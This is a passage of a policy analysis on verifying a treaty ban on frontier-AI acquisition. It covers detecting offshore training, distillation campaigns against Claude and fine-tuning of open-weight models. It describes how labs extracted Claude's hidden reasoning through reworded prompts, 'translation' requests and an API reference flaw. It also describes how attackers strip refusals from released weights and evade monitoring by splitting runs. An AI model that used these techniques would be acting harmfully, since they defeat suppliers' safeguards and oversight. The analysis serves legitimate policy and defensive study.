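Inspectors have one advantage when a restricted state trains a model abroad rather than at home, because the host has its own records of the customer. The state cannot easily destroy those records unless the host is an accomplice.

Identifying the customer is a natural first step. It matters even more under an acquisition ban than in MIRI's draft, because suppliers may lawfully train frontier models, and a large run in their data centres is suspicious only if it belongs to somebody else. The host should learn who ultimately owns the customer, who is paying, and who will receive the weights. The Malaysian company with local directors shows how easily a formal check can fail. A state could also rent through a reseller, or through a friendly foreign company with a real business of its own.

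Billing records are harder to disguise. Running 1,000 chips for 30 days takes 720,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.8 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. If a new company with no products runs up a bill that size, that is reason to contact it. But if the bill is split among 125 accounts, each owes $14,400, which any small software company might pay.

Power records help mainly with large runs. With servers and cooling, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them use about 1.4 megawatts, while the 50,000 chips in the frontier example use about 70. An inspector can also use power to check a data centre's declarations:

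undeclared computation = computation estimated from power use − computation in declared jobs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar comparison using power meters and other sensors. Trusted machines would also rerun parts of the declared jobs to check them. The estimate has to be accurate, because a data centre with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent use performs about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, and an error of 10 per cent is as large as the whole illegal run in the example.

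### Telling training from serving

A customer might say that its chips are answering users' questions or, under the American exemption, recommending products. The first step in MIRI's monitoring is therefore to establish whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

Training a model and running a public chatbot usually look different from the outside. During training, the chips work in sync and exchange large updates at regular intervals, so their power use rises and falls together. A public chatbot is busiest when its users are awake, and its separate copies need to exchange little data.

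Newer training methods blur this difference. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, most of the chips may spend most of their time generating answers, which looks much like serving users. A careful customer could also add pointless computation to smooth out the power readings.

An inspector would have to look at the data itself to settle the matter. Baker and colleagues describe two methods: network taps, which intercept the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared use, and security features inside the chips that record the chips' activity. Taps could be fitted to existing equipment, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. They expect both methods to remain open to evasion until engineers solve several problems. Their study covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, so the 30-day run on 1,000 chips would fall outside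 it.

For now, on-site inspection would therefore depend heavily on people. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant devices are ready. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the easiest to introduce, but are unsure how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Both factors probably make offshore training easier to expose than training at home, because it involves the host's technicians, who owe nothing to the restricted state.

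Inspectors would also have to enter data centres in supplier countries. If an AI treaty copied the nuclear treaty's inspections, inspectors would go to the restricted state while the training took place abroad.

### Pooling the hosts' reports

Hosts can find a divided run only by combining what they know. Each could send a common registry the customer's ultimate owner, the number and type of chips, the dates, and an estimate of the computation. The registry would add up the figures for each owner:

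2.6 × 10²³ × 4 = 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and notice that the total had passed the limit.

The reporting threshold would have to be far below the limit on training. A registry that received reports only of runs above 10²² FLOP would detect the four-way split but not the 125 servers. Lowering the threshold to a single server would catch both, but would also produce a vast number of reports about innocent customers. Cloud companies would object, with some justification, that the registry revealed their customers' business to competitors and foreign governments.

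If the owners' names were false, the registry could still look for matching patterns of network traffic. Servers in different countries that exchange 60 gigabytes at the same moment every six hours are probably working on the same model. Collecting traffic data would be more intrusive than collecting names, so it might be better to do so only in cases that already looked suspicious.

The registry would also need reports every few days, because monthly ones could arrive after the training was over. Even stopping a run early may be too late, since developers normally save copies of a model during training, and a late copy may be nearly as good as the finished model. If the host cuts off a customer on day 25 of a 29-day run, the customer may already have downloaded a model with 86 per cent of the planned training.

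Splitting a job has a cost for the cheat as well. If each of four hosts has an independent chance of 0.1 of recognising a false customer, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

With 125 hosts, each with only a 0.01 chance of detecting the false customer, the chance that at least one does is about 0.72. The real figure would be lower if the state used the same well-made front company everywhere, since a disguise that fooled one host would probably fool the others. Having hosts check customers in different ways helps keep the chances independent. A host that finds a false customer also has to warn the rest.

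## Distillation from a model's outputs

Training a frontier model from scratch takes tens of thousands of chips. Distillation avoids part of that work by training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). A restricted state can do this without holding the teacher's weights, and the supplier's machines generate the training data.

### How a student learns from a teacher

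The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, matches the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. Suppose a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 0.90, Sydney at 0.08 and Melbourne at 0.02, while the student gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Training reduces a measure of the mismatch called cross-entropy:

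−(0.90 ln 0.50 + 0.08 ln 0.40 + 0.02 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.74

The loss reaches its minimum, about 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student therefore learns how much probability the teacher assigns to each wrong answer, as well as which answer is right.

Anyone can read these probabilities from an open-weight model. The API of a closed model usually returns only text, or at most the probabilities of a few leading tokens, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* considers the original method impossible there. A customer could repeat a question and count the answers, but measuring Melbourne's 0.02 to within about half a percentage point would take

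0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 780 queries

for a single token.

Distillers of closed models therefore collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them token by token, like any other text. They particularly want the teacher's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers. According to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, this material mostly enters after the student's basic training, in sets of around a million prompts. (Nathan Lambert helped to build Olmo 3, an American open model, and writes the Interconnects newsletter.)

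A teacher can also act as a grader. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. The student learns from its own text and gets only the scores from the teacher. Scoring every attempt uses up queries quickly. At eight attempts per task, 150,000 queries would cover fewer than 19,000 tasks. Lambert adds that graders are messy to work with and that the strongest models cost too much to use this way.

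### What passes to the student

A student model can learn a way of reasoning from few examples. In early 2025 a Stanford-led team trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent, and to 57 per cent when the team also made it think for longer. The student probably knew most of the mathematics already and learned from Gemini how to use it.

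The form of the teacher's reasoning also matters. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained student models to carry out tasks on simulated websites and varied what they saw of the teacher's reasoning.

| Teacher's reasoning in the training data | Tasks the student completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut off after 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
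| Cut off after 250 characters per block | 26.8% |
| Complete, from a teacher with a larger thinking budget | 24.4% |

Students trained on truncated reasoning did worse than those trained on no reasoning, perhaps because they learned to stop in mid-thought. The last row is more surprising, since more thinking should make a better teacher. According to the paper, this teacher worked out more internally and wrote down only a summary, which gave the student less to learn from.

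However, a distiller may not need the teacher's reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a generator to write reasoning in a style familiar to student models from the same family. With questions and answers held fixed, students trained on this reasoning scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher in two comparisons than students trained on the teacher's own. Hiding a model's reasoning while still showing good answers may therefore protect against distillation less than the supplier expects.

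Some traits pass between models without appearing in the text. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but only if it had started from the same base model as the first. A model that a foreign laboratory trains from its own base model should rarely pick up traits this way.

Distillation tends not to transfer safeguards. A student model trained on a teacher's coding answers is unlikely to learn the refusals that the teacher would give to someone building a weapon. The student may still acquire dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that distillation can help a model reach dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges hardly mention those subjects. If so, a supplier cannot close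 this route by blocking only dangerous questions.

The teacher's answers also do not include the training tasks, software and engineering used to build it, and a model's quality increasingly depends on these. Evidence on whether copying answers can replace them has shifted. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-weight model. The model scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition after distillation from DeepSeek's larger R1 model, and 47 per cent after reinforcement learning alone. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning now tends to give the better result, and predicts that capable distillers will use both.

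### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories had gone through resellers.

MiniMax sent most of the traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek, whose campaign was much smaller, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against set criteria.

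In September, Anthropic said it had stopped further distillation campaigns by seven laboratories. The figure of 151 million exchanges in some reports is correct but covers only Alibaba, from May to July.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
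| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, gives an earlier count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. That count overlaps with the later one, so the two cannot be added.

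Not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Anthropic in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and has campaigned for chip export controls. Its account is detailed enough to take seriously, but nobody outside the company can check it without its logs. Treaty inspectors would have the same problem unless suppliers had to open their records.

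### The American advisory and its dates

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House took up the accusation in April, in a memo in which the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, blamed mostly China-based actors. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

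China rejected the advisory the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry told Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, had earlier replied that distillation is a widely used technique and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Neither reply addresses the fraudulent accounts.

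The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the twelve were available.

| Models on the advisory's list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
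| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI never used. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or to the smaller GPT-4.1 models, from April 2025. So at most three of the twelve models could have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

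DeepSeek released a new V3 in March 2025 and a new R1 in May, and these could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews. It released further versions of V3 until December 2025, late enough to have used every model on the list. But GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, so if the advisory means those later versions of V3, its dates are wrong. The agencies may have merged evidence about several DeepSeek models under the two best-known names.

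The entry for Moonshot is also doubtful. The advisory says the company used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3 much, and Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed were aimed at its Opus models. The entry even includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing almost any use.

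These errors make the advisory poor proof that a particular model came from a particular teacher, which an accuser would have to show if a treaty banned distillation by name. They do not clear DeepSeek or Moonshot, because Anthropic's evidence is separate. "Awareness" alone would not make China responsible, since it falls short of direction or control.

### How much the campaigns delivered

The agencies and Anthropic think these campaigns explain much of China's progress. In February Anthropic said the accused laboratories' apparently rapid advances depended "in significant part" on American models. Lambert and several other specialists disagree, and think the campaigns explain rather little of the progress.

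Interconnects replied that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. It took the other two campaigns more seriously because, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the corresponding part of Olmo 3's training. Even so, it doubted that distillation was crucial to these laboratories' results. It pointed out that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student must generate its own attempts, and that training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student unexpectedly worse. Lambert says that teams building fully open models have struggled to use the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

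*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distilled answers give a student model a start on hard problems, and that most of its improvement then comes from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that a model could learn to reason without that start, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an American developer that also trains on other models' outputs. He thinks that Chinese companies could hire experts to write training examples, as American companies do, and that they distil mainly because it is cheaper.

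Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data. Anthropic, however, reports that in its own research distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

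Benchmarks cannot show how much distillation has helped Chinese models. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November, according to SCSP's approximate reading of an index that combines more than 50 tests. If distillation had been the main cause of the earlier progress, the gap probably would not have tripled while the alleged campaigns continued. But American laboratories were also speeding up, and the gap might have grown even more without distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from distillation.

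The sceptics seem right that distillation alone would not keep a laboratory at the frontier, but they are talking about companies with thousands of chips and experienced staff. A restricted state without either would depend more on the teacher model, and might be content to match last year's frontier in a few useful fields. Distillation would also save the state time, which matters if the ban is meant to delay acquisition rather than prevent it.

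### The computation needed

Distillation is hard to stop with a limit on computation. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contain

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens

Training a model that uses 30 billion weights for each token on all of this text once takes

6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is below the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold that MIRI's draft treaty sets for new training runs. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could finish the run in about ten days.

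The result depends on the length of the exchanges. With this student, the run reaches 10²² FLOP at about 3,500 tokens per exchange, and long coding sessions can easily exceed that token count.

| Training data | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million exchanges of 20,000 tokens | 20 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 32 billion | 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens | 160 billion | 2.9 × 10²² FLOP |
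| 151 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 302 billion | 5.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 16 million exchanges of 25,000 tokens | 400 billion | 7.2 × 10²² FLOP |

A monitoring line at 10²² FLOP would therefore catch a laboratory that trained on everything it had collected, if the exchanges were long. But distillers usually train on only the best material, and the first row, about the size Lambert describes, is well below the line. A regulator could lower the line, but would then have to review a lot of routine fine-tuning.

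This calculation excludes the computation needed to train the student's base model and to run any reinforcement learning after distillation, including generating the student's own attempts. Training a base model from scratch takes far more computation than distillation, though a state can download an open-weight model instead. The reinforcement learning might well exceed the threshold. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, which is more convincing for a whole training programme than for the distillation step alone.

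The third omission is the teacher's work. A trillion-weight teacher that used all its weights for every token would need

2 × 10¹² × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ = 6.4 × 10²² FLOP

to write the answers, about eleven times what the student needs to learn from them. That computation takes place in the supplier's data centre, where a limit on the restricted state's chips does not apply. The supplier's records of its customers are the better place to look.

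### What the supplier can see

No single request looks suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. The company becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Investigators also look at how accounts behave. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The joint advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate. To identify the laboratory behind the accounts, Anthropic compared network addresses and technical details of the requests. In Moonshot's case those details matched the public profiles of senior staff.

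A patient distiller could avoid most of these signs. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which is a lot for a person but not for a busy coding program. Collecting a million examples over 90 days through 500 accounts would take only

1,000,000 / (90 × 500) ≈ 22 requests per account per day

which is less than many ordinary customers send.

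At that level, false alarms become a serious problem. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 500 that belong to distillers. A test that catches 90 per cent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 450 distillers' accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. The supplier would do better to ask flagged customers for proof of identity, as Anthropic now sometimes does, than to ban them automatically.

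Resellers make identification much harder. These proxy services, also called transfer stations, open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people in countries that the supplier does not serve. One managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

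When a supplier bans a reseller's accounts, it cuts off several laboratories for a short time, along with customers whose only offence may have been evading a regional restriction. Anthropic now tries to trace the traffic to an organisation before acting, so that it can close all of that organisation's accounts at once.

Suppliers can detect more distillation by sharing information. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu wanted training data on hacking. It gave up on Fable 5 because Anthropic's safeguards got in the way, had another American company's model solve the security problems, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Each supplier saw only its own part of the process, and the whole was visible only when their records were combined. The agencies recommend sharing between model developers, cloud companies and the services that resell access to many models. A treaty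 could require it, since a supplier that shares nothing weakens the defences of all the others.

### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Suppliers also try to make their answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which is a sensible precaution because student models learned badly from the summarising teacher in the web experiment. Distillers have responded by looking for ways to get the full reasoning. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests, then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked. Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

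Moonshot and DeepSeek used a weakness in Claude's API to extract its hidden reasoning. The API returned a coded reference to that reasoning so that a customer could continue a conversation. The laboratories saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common step in such attacks.

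A supplier can also change its answers, as the advisory recommends for suspected distillers. One method, antidistillation sampling, uses a stand-in student model to estimate which plausible next tokens would most harm a model trained on them, then makes those tokens a little more likely. The answer should still be useful to a reader but work badly as training data.

*DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defences that alter, poison or restrict a model's outputs, and found that most gave limited protection even against the simplest attacker. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that antidistillation sampling can look effective when researchers test the student model straight after distillation, but then fail once the student has gone through reinforcement learning.

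*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that the verdict on the same defence changed with assumptions about how many queries the attacker could send, how much data it had and how it used the API. The paper warns against relying on vaguely tested defences to show compliance with regulation. A treaty that let suppliers meet their obligations by installing such a defence would have this weakness. Altering answers also creates a risk that honest customers might get worse work without knowing that the supplier had mistaken them for attackers.

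### Bought and stolen transcripts

A state can also obtain other people's exchanges with a model without dealing with the supplier. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Applications and routing services, which pass requests from users to models, had recorded them. MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which suggests it was meant to collect the exchanges.

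The supplier sees the original requests, but these come from real users with ordinary needs. It never sees the conversations being sold or used for training. Counting exchanges per account doesn't help, because the users may not have known that anyone was collecting their conversations.

Thieves can also steal transcripts from intermediaries. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos planted unique web links and passwords in about two million prompts to see whether anyone would use them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders had been copying traffic at three companies that run models for others, and that none of the three had noticed. Some sellers on a marketplace for AI services offered the lowest prices and recorded what customers sent. A few of the people who obtained prompts tried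 the passwords, so at least some were looking for systems to break into rather than training data.

Suppliers could use the same trick to learn which resellers leak conversations. A supplier could buy access through a suspected reseller, plant a unique link in each conversation, and watch for any that are opened. But a careful buyer of the transcripts would never open the links, and training on a transcript does not open them. The remaining evidence would be informers, payments to data vendors, and tests run on the finished student model.

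Developers can get some transcripts without buying them, because researchers have published large collections of conversations with chatbots. The web also now contains so much AI-written text that a developer could hardly keep all of it out of a new model's training data. If a treaty forbade training on any output of a frontier model, training almost any new language model would violate it.

### Telling distillation from ordinary use

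The volume of requests is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a state has distilled a model. The Stanford team changed a model's performance with only 1,000 examples, while a popular application may send millions of requests without being used to train a model. Suppliers can still use a volume limit to decide when to investigate a customer.

Defining the ban by purpose comes closer to the treaty's aim. A ministry that uses a frontier model to translate documents is not trying to acquire one, whereas a ministry that collects the model's reasoning to train another model may be. But the same exchanges can be used for translation and then, months later, for training. A definition based on purpose also covers conduct that has little to do with copying answers. Alibaba used Claude to help build its software for developing models, and a state could do the same without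 training on any of Claude's answers.

The industry mostly relies on contracts to control distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading American developers, separates authorised from adversarial distillation, and SCSP also calls authorisation the key distinction. This suits companies that want to protect their business but not an acquisition ban, because a friendly supplier could permit a restricted state to distil its best model. The nuclear treaty, by comparison, prohibits such a state from receiving a warhead even with the owner's consent.

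A developer can also easily satisfy a contract test. *TraceForge* took all the training data for its generator from Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms allow this. In a variant, Qwen also wrote the answers, so no text from Claude or OpenAI's models entered the student's training, and the results were about the same. If Qwen had learned from Claude, as Anthropic says of several earlier Qwen models, a new developer could pass some of Claude's abilities to its student without breaking any agreement.

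Existing law has similar limits. According to Just Security, it is unsettled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, and American computer-crime law may fit better because the distillers used fraudulent credentials. Such charges depend on how the distiller obtained the outputs, so they would not cover a state that paid for an account in its own name.

The ban itself is best based on the result, meaning whether a restricted state ends up with a frontier model. If it does, it has broken the ban, however many queries it sent and whatever the contract said. The accuser would not have to prove which teacher model the state had used, so mistakes like those in the American advisory would matter less. A small student model that only sorts hospital records would remain legal.

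However, a result test can be applied only once the model exists, so the treaty still needs a purpose test to cover attempts, such as a state programme that has collected ten million exchanges but not yet trained on them. A state could also stop just below the frontier and repeat the process every few months with a newer teacher model, staying close behind the frontier without ever quite having a frontier model.

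## Fine-tuning released models

Once a state has downloaded an open-weight model, it can fine-tune it without anyone's permission. Companies, universities and hobbyists in most countries already hold copies of such models lawfully. Distilling a closed model, by contrast, depends on answers from the supplier, who can stop providing them.

Licences for released models rarely prevent fine-tuning. According to TechInformed, the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, permits use, modification and distribution, and its extra conditions for large commercial services do not apply to internal use. A defence ministry could run and modify K3 on its own servers without telling anyone.

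A ban on acquiring frontier models therefore has to say whether a restricted state breaks it by holding a released model or by altering it, and whether a supplier breaks it by publishing one. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) forbids its parties to "stockpile or retain" chemical weapons as well as to acquire them. This works for shells in depots because inspectors can count them and watch them being destroyed, but nobody can count the copies of a published model. A ban on holding one would also apply to a hospital that uses it to summarise records, as well as to a government ministry. A ban on altering models would cover much ordinary business, since companies fine-tune open models to answer customers or search contracts. A ban on publishing would apply to a small number of developers who act in the open.

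### How far the open models trail

The value of this route to a state depends on how good the released models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

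The gap between open and closed models grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so figures from launch day understate how far open models usually lag. Developers may also have had stronger closed models in private before they released them.

Other measurements give longer gaps, especially for hacking. The research group Epoch AI collects several of its own in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks of various abilities.

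| Measurement | Gap |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Public benchmarks, LessWrong post | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, LessWrong post | 8 to 10 months |

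The last two rows suggest that open models look better on tests with public questions. Developers may tune their models to these tests, or the answers may end up in the training data. Three to seven months is a fair summary for late 2026, though the true figure may be somewhat longer.

With a gap this short, who is in breach depends on how a treaty defines "frontier". If it counted any model less than 90 days behind the best closed one, then on Raschka's figures K3.1 Pro would have been banned from 4 November until the end of the month and lawful afterwards. If it counted any model within six months, K3.1 Pro and Ergo would both have been frontier models on 3 December, and every restricted state with a copy of either would have acquired a frontier model without training anything.

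### What further training adds

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is the clearest recent example of what further training can do to a released model. The launch post on Kimi's website describes it as K3 with substantially more computation spent on later training, much of it reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. K3 was already public, so another laboratory could have started from the same model.

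| Moonshot's own test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting real software flaws | 33.3% | 81.0% |
| Long coding tasks | 55.95% | 61.2% |
| False claims on deliberately hard questions | 23.4% | 8.3% |

Raschka's figures allow a rough conversion into time. K3 was 95 days behind at its release, which Moonshot had planned for the end of July. If it kept to that date, K3 would have been about 95 + 96 = 191 days behind by 4 November. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on that day, so the extra training was worth about

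191 − 64 = 127 days

of progress at the frontier. A restricted state could not count on gaining as much. Moonshot built the original model, has experienced staff, and had prepared a huge stock of training tasks. It has not published how much computation it used.

Smaller projects can still gain a lot in one field. In July 2025 the Agentica project and the company Together AI published DeepSWE, an open model with 32 billion weights that they had trained by reinforcement learning on about 4,500 programming tasks. The share of problems it solved on a standard programming test rose from about 23 to 42 per cent. The training took six days on 64 H100 chips. At 40 per cent use, which is generous for reinforcement learning, that comes to at most about

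64 × 518,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

or roughly a hundredth of a per cent of the frontier run in the earlier example.

Further training can also remove a model's refusals. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. It still did about as well as before on ordinary tests. AISI likewise calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. A state may not need to remove the refusals itself, since hobbyists publish versions of popular open models without them.

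Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks and a programming environment for the hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. This result was much weaker than Moonshot's, probably because gpt-oss was far smaller than K3 and OpenAI had already given it a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. Removing refusals thus seems easy and reliable, while raising ability depends on the base model and on how much training its developer has already done.

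### Abilities filtered out before release

A developer can try to leave a dangerous ability out of the weights. Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both before release and kept the general coding tasks.

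Moonshot then tested the filter's effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained without the filter solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports. Without the filter, later training raised K3's score by 57.2 percentage points. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth.

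Further training would probably restore those 9.5 points, though nobody appears to have published a test of this. The released model already solves 81 per cent of the tasks, and a state could assemble its own training tasks from publicly disclosed flaws. Whether training would restore the points matters less because the state would have a model that solves 81 per cent even if it restored none of them.

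Filtering worked better in an experiment on biological knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material relevant to biological weapons removed. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. Filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks.

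That is a strong result by the standards of the field, but the attack was small for a state:

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 could do this in about nine hours. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop a hobbyist or a small criminal group, but not whether it would stop a ministry with a thousand times the computation and better data. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question.

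The two cases may differ because much of the biology consisted of facts, which a model cannot learn if they are missing from its training data. Hacking is closer to a skill, and a model learns much of it by becoming very good at programming, so developers would find it hard to filter out hacking without making the model worse at programming.

Other researchers have tried to train models to resist tampering after release. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested such defences and found that small changes to the attack, even a different random seed, could defeat them. A treaty should not treat a released model as safe just because its developer says it resists fine-tuning.

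### A limit on computation

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, bans any "post-training" run above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. It counts all further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Post-training runs above 10²² FLOP must be reported beforehand and may use only methods on an approved list.

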